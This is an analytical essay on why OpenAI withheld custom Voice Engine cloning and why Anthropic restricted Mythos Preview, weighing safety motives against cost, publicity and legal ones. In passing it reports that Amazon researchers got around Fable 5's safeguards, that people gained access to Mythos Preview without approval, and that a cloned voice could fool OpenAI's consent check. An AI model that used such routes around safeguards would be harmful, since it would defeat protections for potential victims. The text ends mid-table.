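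## OpenAI's Voice Engine, from 2024: a preview without a general release

On 29 March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a model that could copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) said the company would "preview but not widely release" the technology for the time being. OpenAI cited the risk of misuse, which it said was especially worrying in an election year.

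Many people had already heard Voice Engine, because ChatGPT had used it to read answers aloud since September 2023. The only use OpenAI withheld was letting customers choose whose voice the model copied.

### One model, three uses

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company trained the model on recordings paired with transcripts, so that it learned which sounds a speaker would probably make when reading a given text. To produce new speech, the model takes a text and a 15-second sample of a voice, starts with random noise, and removes the noise step by step until the result resembles that speaker reading the text. OpenAI does not have to retrain the model for each new speaker.

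Preset and cloned voices are made by the same procedure and differ only in who supplies the sample. For its programming interface (API), which lets developers build its models into their own software, OpenAI made six preset voices from 15-second recordings of professional actors. Willison (2024), who had built a tool with those voices, was surprised that they came from such short samples.

| Use of Voice Engine | Who supplies the sample | Who could use it |
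|---|---|---|
| Spoken answers in ChatGPT | OpenAI | ChatGPT users, from September 2023 |
| Six preset voices in the API | OpenAI | Developers, from November 2023 |
| Custom voices | The customer | A few partners, from late 2023 |

OpenAI says it first developed Voice Engine in late 2022. Outsiders cannot confirm that date, but they have been able to hear the model's output since September 2023. OpenAI has also named outside users who cloned voices with it. HeyGen, which makes video avatars for businesses, used it to translate videos in the speaker's own voice. Three doctors at the Lifespan health system in Rhode Island used it to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, working from a video she had recorded for a school project. OpenAI chose these examples, but HeyGen and the doctors could contradict its account if it were false.

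OpenAI was already using Voice Engine in its products when it held back custom voices, which rules out some of the usual explanations other than safety. It had enough computing power to run the model for ChatGPT's users, and it thought the quality good enough to sell. A lack of computing power or quality is harder to dismiss as an explanation for LaMDA or the first Claude. But OpenAI also gave up less, since it could still earn money from the preset voices.

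### The plan for 100 developers

In March 2024, OpenAI briefed reporters on a plan to offer custom voices to as many as 100 developers, who would have to apply, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. By the time of the announcement, it had shared the tool with about 10. A spokesperson said the company had scaled back the release after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and people in creative work.

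An abandoned plan is better evidence than a statement of concern that a company would otherwise have released a model. A company that never meant to sell cloned voices could have published the same warnings about impersonation. But it would have had little reason to tell reporters about an application process and how many places it would offer, because it would soon have had to explain why nobody could apply. OpenAI also described the plan to people outside the company before it changed course.

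Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the developers who would otherwise have released a product leave a plan like this, and that one in twenty of the others do. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.05, or 10, so an observer who was 50% confident that a developer would otherwise have released its product would become about 91% confident after seeing such a plan. For a statement of concern, the ratio would be close to 1.

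However, the plan was for a pilot. It shows that OpenAI would probably have given custom voices to about ten times as many developers, but not that it was about to offer them to everyone. The cancellation doesn't show OpenAI's reasons either. Feedback from policymakers may have persuaded the company that the tool was dangerous, or that releasing it would be unpopular. People in creative work had their own reasons to object. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* notes that fear of losing dubbing work had contributed to the actors' strike of 2023.

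A trademark application also suggests that OpenAI planned a commercial launch. On 19 March, ten days before the announcement, OpenAI applied to register "Voice Engine". uspto.report, which republishes American trademark records, shows that OpenAI filed on the basis that it intended to use the name, and that the application covered software kits and an API for developers. Applicants must declare this intention in good faith, so the filing is slightly stronger evidence than an informal statement of plans. But it costs only a few hundred dollars, and AI Business' *OpenAI Offers Clue to Voice Assistant Plans* points out that companies often register names they never use. The application also covered speech software in general, including voice assistants, so OpenAI could have wanted the name for its preset voices.

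The fate of the trademark application is just as ambiguous. According to the trademark record for *VOICE ENGINE*, the examiner issued a final refusal in May 2025, and the application lapsed that September when OpenAI did not respond. Three months later, OpenAI was offering the same ability under the name Custom Voices, so the lapse doesn't show that it had dropped the product.

The other sign that OpenAI may have expected to sell Voice Engine is a reported price. Engadget's *OpenAI says it can clone a voice from just 15 seconds* reported TechCrunch's finding that Voice Engine might cost $15 per million characters, or about 162,500 words, which would undercut the voice-cloning start-up ElevenLabs. At 150 words a minute, that is about 83 cents per hour of speech. But OpenAI had charged the same rate for its preset voices since November 2023, so the figure may not have been a new price for cloning.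 The briefing about the pilot remains the strongest of the three pieces of evidence, because only the briefing was clearly about custom voices.

### What OpenAI sells now

OpenAI limited custom voices to a short list of partners for more than a year after the preview, as BGR reported. In March 2025 OpenAI said it was exploring ways for developers to bring their own voices that would "align with our safety standards". On 22 December 2025 it announced "broader access" in *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025). There it recommended custom voices to organisations that wanted a recognisable brand voice, and said it limited them to "eligible customers" to ensure safe use.

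That was still the arrangement in late 2026. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), which introduced a newer voice model to developers in September, tells customers who want a custom voice to ask the sales team whether they are eligible. So OpenAI now sells cloned voices, but only to eligible customers and no longer under the name Voice Engine.

An approved customer has to upload two recordings. In the first, the speaker reads a set sentence in one of 16 languages, agreeing that OpenAI may make a synthetic model of their voice. The second, up to a minute long, is the sample that the model copies. OpenAI rejects the request if the two voices do not match or if the speaker departs from the script. Each organisation can make at most 20 voices.

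In 2024 OpenAI had said it believed any broad release should have two safeguards. One was a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and the consent recording is a version of that. The other was a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. OpenAI's guide for developers does not mention such a list or define an eligible customer. Still, by naming the safeguards OpenAI gave outsiders more to check than it did with GPT-2, when it set no conditions that they could later compare with its conduct.

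Ordinary ChatGPT users cannot clone a voice. When OpenAI gave the app a new voice model in July 2026, it kept a fixed set of voices and added safeguards against imitating real people, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI began marking the audio with an inaudible watermark that its public verification tool can detect.

### Why the preview lasted so long

Election risk is the easiest explanation to test because the election had a fixed date. If fear of faked candidates had been the only obstacle, OpenAI could have widened access soon after the US election in November 2024. It waited another 13 months and then opened the tool only to selected customers. Election risk may explain why OpenAI cut the pilot in March 2024, but it cannot explain most of the delay.

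Voice AI also had an active market. When OpenAI released another voice model in August 2025, VentureBeat described competition as heating up and named ElevenLabs as a rival.

OpenAI announced in June 2024 that GPT-4o, a model that handles speech as well as text, would also speak only in preset voices. Because the company applied the same restriction to a new model, the restriction was more likely a policy than a result of neglect. OpenAI may still have turned to other work. The Decoder observed in March 2025 that GPT-4o seemed to have replaced Voice Engine, which would explain why the company stopped promoting the older model.

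Legal risk affects companies that offer voice cloning, but it is at most part of the reason OpenAI restricted custom voices. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers voice cloning only in the United States, and not in Illinois, according to a copy of its documentation that Tech Dev Notes (2026) published in June. The documentation gives no reason, but Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their voiceprints without consent. A developer worried mainly about such laws would probably exclude certain places, as xAI did, rather than restrict access by customer, as OpenAI did.

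Publicity is a plausible motive for the announcement, which combined a warning with impressive demonstrations. It is a poor explanation for the almost 21 months of restriction that followed, just as it was for the nine months of work on GPT-2. Fear of bad publicity explains the restriction better. *Developers criticize OpenAI for disabling the AI voice for ChatGPT* (Jones, 2024) reported that OpenAI disabled one of ChatGPT's preset voices in May 2024 after listeners said it sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson. This happened too late to influence the March decision, but it would have given OpenAI's executives a reason not to let the general public create voices.

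The best evidence about OpenAI's motive may be a feature it did release. On 16 October 2026, OpenAI let all its API customers create a voice from a written description, such as "a calm adult voice with an American accent", but still required approval to copy a voice from a recording. The two features serve much the same customers, but OpenAI restricted the one that makes it far easier to imitate a particular person. It could have done so to reserve the more valuable feature for large accounts, but a worry about impersonation explains the choice more directly. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI worried more about the victims or about being blamed.

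### Other voice systems whose makers cited misuse

Meta had made a similar decision nine months before OpenAI's preview. In June 2023 it described Voicebox, which could imitate a voice from a two-second sample, and said it would not publish the model or its code because of the potential for misuse. It published a research paper, audio samples and a description of a classifier that could distinguish Voicebox's output from real speech. No launch plan for Voicebox is public, but Meta's usual practice suggests it would otherwise have released the model. Only a month earlier, it had released a family of speech models that anyone could download. As with GPT-2, the developer's departure from its normal practice is fairly good evidence that something about this model was different.

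The evidence that safety concerns held back a release is weaker for VALL-E 2, which Microsoft's researchers described in June 2024. They reported that it matched human speech on two standard tests, and warned that people could use it to impersonate a speaker or fool voice identification. But they also called it purely a research project and said Microsoft had no plans to put it into a product or give the public access. If that is accurate, the danger did not stop a launch, because none was planned. Microsoft was also not opposed to voice cloning in general, since in December 2025 it listed "custom voice uploads" among the features of the audio models on its platform for businesses.

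### What withholding achieves when a substitute is on sale

In 2024, anyone could clone a voice without these companies. Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024) noted that several start-ups already sold the technology, some of them to the general public. It also reported that thousands of New Hampshire voters had received calls that imitated President Biden's voice just before the state's primary that January. OpenAI had given custom voices only to a few partners by then, so whoever made the calls almost certainly used another tool. By 2026, xAI, a large AI developer, was also selling voice cloning, which let customers copy a voice from a clip of up to two minutes.

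Withholding a tool prevents only the harm that people would not do with a substitute. If 1,000 fraudsters wanted a cloned voice and 950 of them would buy one elsewhere, OpenAI's refusal would stop at most 50. Price makes little difference to someone faking a single call. At $15 per million characters, a 500-character message costs less than a cent, so even a much more expensive rival would be cheap enough.

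The usual reply is that a large company's release would create new users. OpenAI says more than 150 million people speak to ChatGPT each week. If it gave all of them a cloning button and one in 100,000 used it to deceive somebody, that would be 1,500 people, many of whom would never have looked for a specialist tool. That rate is invented, but the example shows why OpenAI's decision matters even though ElevenLabs exists. The argument supports keeping cloning out of ChatGPT much more strongly than it supports cutting a pilot from 100 developers to 10, since OpenAI could have vetted 100 applicants individually.

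A large company can also influence what others regard as normal. If OpenAI had sold cloned voices without checks in 2024, smaller firms would have found it harder to justify stricter rules, and competitors might have hurried to match it, as they did after ChatGPT. There is little evidence that OpenAI's caution made other companies more cautious. Start-ups continued to sell cloning, and xAI joined them. OpenAI also urged banks to stop using voices to identify customers, but the tools already on sale made that necessary whether or not OpenAI released its own.

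Other companies' voice-cloning products also weaken OpenAI's present safeguards. A fraudster who has cloned a victim's voice with one of them could try to make the clone read OpenAI's consent sentence, and that recording would then match the sample of the victim's voice. OpenAI may be able to detect the synthetic speech, and it must also approve customers. But a fraudster who already has a working clone has little reason to apply for access.

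## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: a withheld model that outsiders could test

In April 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected organisations, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Outsiders had far more to examine than they did with the first Claude. A British government institute tested Mythos Preview twice, companies ran it on their own code, and a journalist read a draft of the announcement 12 days before Anthropic published the final version.

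### From leak to launch

The draft was among nearly 3,000 unpublished files Anthropic had left in a publicly searchable data store. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported the leak on 26 March, after two outside security researchers had reviewed the files. In the draft, Anthropic wrote that it had finished training a model called Claude Mythos, which it believed posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. It planned to give organisations early access so that they could strengthen their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model and blamed the leak on human error.

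The official announcement followed on 7 April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company decided not to make the model generally available "largely" because of its cybersecurity skills. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was also available to launch partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use it only for defensive security work. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic wrote that it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", but hoped to offer models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

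On 9 June, nine weeks later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but with strong safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted Glasswing partners.

### What the British institute measured

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, tested the model's hacking skills in two ways. One was a set of puzzles in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any puzzle at that level before April 2025.

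The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems there, so the failure is weak evidence of how it would handle the equipment itself.

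AISI cautioned that the simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked defensive software that real companies often have. The tests also did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms, and they gave it initial access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems on its own, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

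In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the model. It finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. The earlier version had finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, but that difference is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally capable models given ten attempts each would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The industrial simulation is better evidence, because no model, including the earlier version, had completed it before.

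AISI was also running out of tests hard enough to measure the limits of the model's ability. Its collection of shorter tasks included six that would take an expert more than eight hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

Outside testers can only measure the version a developer gives them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early comparisons used an internal version that was much weaker than the one Glasswing partners received on 7 April. AISI's first results were for the weaker version, so for several weeks the best independent evidence understated the capabilities of the model Anthropic was withholding. This made Anthropic's claim look less impressive, but a developer could also give testers a version that makes its claim look stronger.

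### How far ahead was it?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in June. It distinguished finding a flaw in software from turning a known flaw into a working attack, two skills that Anthropic had described together.

For the second skill, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into a single index and plotted models' scores by date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview and had caused no disaster when OpenAI launched it. Epoch AI replied that some of them had compared GPT-5.5 with the weaker early version of Mythos Preview, and that many of the older tests were too easy to show a difference between the two models.

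A seven-month lead is substantial, but it also limits how long withholding the model could help. If the trend continued, other developers would have models this capable by about the end of 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

Epoch AI was less sure about the first skill, finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and they might have found many of these flaws with older models if they had searched as hard.

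Two other tests partly separate the model's skill from the money spent on searching. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had reportedly checked their code with several AI tools before Glasswing. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in the code and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find.

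The security firm XBOW compared models on the same tasks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. It was weaker at judging which problems mattered in practice. XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. Mythos Preview therefore found more flaws in a given number of attempts, but not always for a given budget, which would also matter to a criminal.

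### What the partners' fixes add

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Anthropic wrote in June that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in total. It also described decades-old flaws in well-known programs, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic published only a hash commitment, a code that lets outsiders check the details later.

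Companies that praise Mythos Preview may be biased, because partners received free use of a scarce model and some of them, such as Amazon and Google, had invested in Anthropic. Mozilla's 271 fixes are better evidence than its opinion that the model was as good as an elite security researcher, because for each fix a programmer had to accept that the flaw was real and change the software.

But a fix does not show who else could have found the flaw. Epoch AI notes that the start-up AISLE got small, freely available models to recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, so those models might not have been able to find the flaws themselves. Still, AISLE's result shows that a list of impressive discoveries is weak evidence that only one model could have made them.

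Soon after the announcement, Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a sceptic who objected that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that people could not evaluate for themselves. The complaint was fair in early April, but by June AISI, XBOW and the curl maintainers had all evaluated the model. Their results were mixed enough to suggest that Anthropic was not controlling what they published. The model's existence and most of the ability Anthropic had claimed were by then beyond doubt, although nobody had shown that it could defeat a well-defended company's security.

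None of these tests could show why Anthropic limited access. AISI would have measured the same 73% if the reason had been a shortage of chips.

### Chips

A shortage of computing power is the strongest alternative explanation, because Anthropic raised it first. In the leaked draft, Anthropic described the model as "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The announcement on 7 April mentioned only the draft's other obstacle to general release, the need for better safeguards.

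Richard Whaling of the security start-up Charlemagne Labs shared Anthropic's worry about misuse but thought Anthropic probably lacked the chips to offer the model widely. Nolan (2026) quotes him in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* and cites estimates that partners might pay about five times the price of Opus.

The question came up again when Anthropic wanted to give the model to about 70 more organisations. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the US government objected, citing security and computing power. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that officials including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute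 is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

That answer was about serving about 120 organisations, so it doesn't show that Anthropic could have served everyone. A company with enough chips to serve 120 organisations might easily have far too few to serve everyone.

Later releases are more informative. Since June, Anthropic has sold Fable 5 to the public while restricting Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model and so should cost about the same to run. A chip shortage would have been a reason to limit both, but Anthropic restricted the one with fewer safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that it did so again in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. This is good evidence that, since June, Anthropic has decided who gets which version out of concern about misuse.

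It is weaker evidence about April, when Anthropic may have had two reasons to hold the model back, concern about misuse and a shortage of chips, either of which would have been enough. In that case its concern about misuse was sincere, but ordinary customers would have had to wait even for a harmless model. A chip shortage alone still cannot explain the terms of Glasswing, which forbade partners from using the model for anything except security. A company that was only short of chips could have charged a high price or kept a waiting list, and would have had no reason to restrict what partners did with the model.

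Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction either. In a footnote to the system card, the company said the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when its models need stronger protections. The choice was therefore voluntary, which is to Anthropic's credit, but outsiders had no published threshold to check it against. Anthropic may also have missed a deadline in the same policy. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that some internal uses of a new model oblige the company to publish a discussion of its risks within 30 days. The system card came out 42 days after staff began using Mythos Preview widely.

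### Large customers and a share sale

Glasswing also helped Anthropic sell to large companies. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told Nolan it was both a responsible safety initiative and good brand-building, an approach that "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". After the credits ran out, partners could keep using the model for $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. The leaked files also described a planned retreat at an English manor house where the heads of European companies would try unreleased Claude capabilities. Anthropic said the retreat was one of a series of such events.

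Early access was useful for winning customers, but that explains the choice of partners better than it explains the restriction. Anthropic could have attracted the same companies by offering them a discount or dedicated support while selling the model to everyone else. It also gave access and money to maintainers of free software, who are unlikely to become large customers.

The third commercial explanation is publicity. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman, whose company was competing for the same investors, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Anthropic's valuation rose from about $380 billion when it announced Mythos Preview to $965 billion in May, but its revenue was also growing very fast, so nobody can say how much of the increase the announcement caused.

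Anthropic launched Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing for the share sale (Fortune, 2026). Neither this June launch nor the decision to withhold a model in April gives much support to the theory that the company timed its safety decisions to suit investors, because the theory would explain both. Anthropic could have withheld a model to seem powerful and responsible, and launched one to raise revenue. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, gave a different reason for the June date, telling Fortune (2026) that the company felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place".

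The leaked draft helps a little here because it shows that Anthropic had written down its worry about attackers, and its plan to give defenders access first, before the public knew about the model. But the draft was meant for publication, so it is advertising copy rather than a private record of the decision. The strongest evidence in it is the sentence about cost, which a company inventing a purely noble motive would have left out.

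On balance, fear of misuse was probably a sufficient reason for withholding Mythos Preview. It was not the only one.

### Does Fable 5 disprove the danger?

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had released a public version less than three months after considering no existing safeguards good enough. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* raised the cynics' question of why the company had released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous.

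Anthropic's own statements strengthen this objection. On 2 June it wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards that it and, as far as it knew, all other developers "have yet to develop". Seven days later it launched Fable 5. By its own later account, it had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before the launch, and outside testers had been attacking the safeguards for weeks. So on 2 June the safeguards existed and were in the last stage of testing. Anthropic may have meant that they were not yet good enough, or it may have published an earlier draft without updating it. Either way, the statement misled anyone who took it to mean that a public release was far away.

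The main reply to the objection is that Anthropic did not release what it had withheld. Mythos Preview never went on general sale. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that Fable and Mythos have the same underlying abilities and differ only in which requests the safeguards let through. When Fable 5 receives a risky request, smaller AI systems called classifiers detect it and pass it to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

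*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Users complained about this. Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, a change it said hurt it with customers. If the company had invented the danger in April, it would still have needed some safeguards in June to appear consistent, but probably not ones that annoyed paying customers this much.

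The argument that repairs had made the world safer by June is weaker. Anthropic acknowledged on 2 June that partners were finding flaws faster than people could check, report and fix them, and its figure of more than 10,000 counts every flaw found, whether or not it had been fixed. Even a finished fix protects only people who install it. Nine weeks of work surely removed some opportunities for attackers, but thousands of known flaws may still have been unfixed when Fable 5 came out.

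Competition had also weakened the case for waiting, as ChatGPT had for Google. The public could already use GPT-5.5, which was not far behind, so each further week of waiting would have prevented less harm than a week in April.

The release of Fable 5 is therefore weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview would have been dangerous without safeguards. A few months without incident after the launch would not settle the question either, just as OpenAI's failure to find misuse of GPT-2 did not settle whether that model was dangerous. Releasing Mythos to everybody, without new safeguards, would have been much stronger evidence against the April claim. Anthropic has moved only partway toward that. In October it opened a wider programme through which qualified security professionals can apply for models with fewer restrictions, including Mythos 5.1.

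### Users nobody had approved

On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum, outside the chosen organisations, had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to The Next Web, the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks.

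Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had spread beyond a supplier's systems. The company had not told the public about the access before Bloomberg asked, and may not have known about it.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak was "bound to happen". He thought thousands of people at the partner companies could use the model. He also said that China must already have it, but offered no evidence.

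The episode weakens the claim that withholding kept the model away from people who might misuse it. Anthropic's list of about 50 organisations covered only those with permission to use the model, and this group got in without it. The group became known because its members were willing to talk to a reporter, whereas a spy agency or criminal gang would have kept quiet. The restriction still mattered, since a handful of intruders is far fewer than the millions of users a public launch would bring. But its benefit depended on security at every partner and supplier, which outsiders could not inspect and Anthropic had evidently not fully ensured.

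### Withdrawn by government order

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an order from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 anywhere. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had stepped in to limit the release of one of the most advanced AI models.

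The order began with a warning from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and that Amazon had told officials. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection.

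The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the danger and that Amazon's method had revealed only minor software flaws. It later tested other models and reported that several weaker ones, from Anthropic and its competitors, could find the same flaws. No independent group has published a comparison that would settle the disagreement.

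Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. It also agreed to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards. On 26 June officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

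The table shows who could use Anthropic's newest Mythos-class models in 2026, and who set the limits.

| Period in 2026 | Access outside Anthropic | Who set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April to 2 June | About 50 organisations | Anthropic, though the White House opposed adding about 70 more |
| 2 to 9 June | Anthropic began adding about 150 organisations | Anthropic, after working with the government |
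| 9 to 12 June | The public (Fable 5) and chosen partners (Mythos 5) | Anthropic |
| 12 to 26 June | Nobody, for either new model | Commerce Department order |
| 26 to 30 June | More than 100 American organisations (Mythos 5) | Commerce Department |
| From 1 July | The public (Fable 5) and chosen partners (Mythos 5) | Anthropic, in coordination with the government |

An ordinary customer would have had trouble telling the situation in the first row from that in the fifth. In both periods, the public could not use Anthropic's strongest model but selected organisations could, the stated danger was misuse by hackers, and Anthropic was improving its safeguards. The difference was that Anthropic chose the restriction in April and publicly objected to one in June.

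Outsiders know that Anthropic paused Fable 5 under an order because the company published the order within hours and an official confirmed it. If the letter had been secret and Anthropic had announced that it was pausing the model to strengthen its protections, every visible fact would have fitted that explanation, including the new classifier. Many people would have praised the company for giving up 19 days of sales. Anthropic would really have lost those sales, but because it was following an order, the loss would have shown nothing about its willingness to make such a sacrifice.

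From about the end of April, the White House's opposition was one reason that more organisations did not have Mythos Preview. Anthropic was trying to expand access by then, so the continued limit during those weeks is not further evidence of the company's caution.

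## Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026

By mid-July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 went back on sale, Anthropic's staff were using a model somewhat more capable than any the company offered to customers. Outsiders learned of this model, which Anthropic called Model 2, on 14 August from the company's *Risk Report* (2026), one of the assessments of its models' dangers that it publishes every few months. Anthropic also disclosed a Model 1, which was about as capable as Mythos 5 and which it did not expect to use widely even internally.

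According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement on Mythos 5" for many internal tasks, but a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been in April. Staff used it heavily to write software, generate AI training data and automate other engineering work.

Lü Qian (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the two scores behind that description. One comes from CoBench, a set of 449 research and engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos 5 50.3% and Mythos Preview 54.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its technical staff would score at least 85%. If the problems are independent, Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Outsiders cannot run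 CoBench because the problems are Anthropic's own. The other score is a general index of ability, on which Model 2 led Mythos 5 by only about 1.5 points, with a wide margin of error. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, equates that lead with about a month of normal progress and guesses that Anthropic did not train Model 2 in many general skills because it was meant for internal work.

### The reason Anthropic gave

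Anthropic wrote in the report, "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally." The reason it gave Axios (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*) was that it routinely trains many exploratory versions of models that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of these.

That is not a restraint claim, but Model 2 has already been reported as a model held back for safety. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), a machine-written summary from the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, states that Anthropic will not release Model 2 "due to increased concerns over AI misalignment and cybersecurity risks". Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its makers' intentions) from "very low" to "low",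 and had cited recent security incidents, but it did not give these as its reason for keeping Model 2 internal. Journalists had similarly reported OpenAI's doubts about GPT-2 as a verdict that it was too dangerous to release.

Anthropic's explanation is fairly believable because the company could have given a more flattering one, that Model 2 was too dangerous to sell, and few people would have questioned it. Still, outsiders cannot rule out other reasons. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 may be too specialised for general use, too dangerous, or likely to help competitors catch up. Demand may have mattered too. Lü cites figures from the payments company Ramp showing that Fable 5 accounted for only 11.4% of business customers' spending on Anthropic's models, so a still stronger model might not have sold well.

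Lü thinks the disclosure was aimed at investors, because it came shortly before Anthropic's share sale and showed that the company was still ahead. Model 2 could serve that purpose without any claim about safety. But the same report contains much that a company would leave out of an advertisement. For example, Anthropic admitted that a wrongly applied setting had switched off its safeguards against biological weapons for about 50,000 outside contractors. The error lasted almost a year and affected some 133 million exchanges with its models.

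### What reviewers saw and what the public did not

Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of the risk report. The report includes a review by Claude, from which Mowshowitz infers that an entire passage about monitoring is missing. He also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review but had not.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later reviewed two sections of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. METR also saw a large amount of other private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It used the same access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic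 in October 2026* (2026), a broader study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

| METR's work | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
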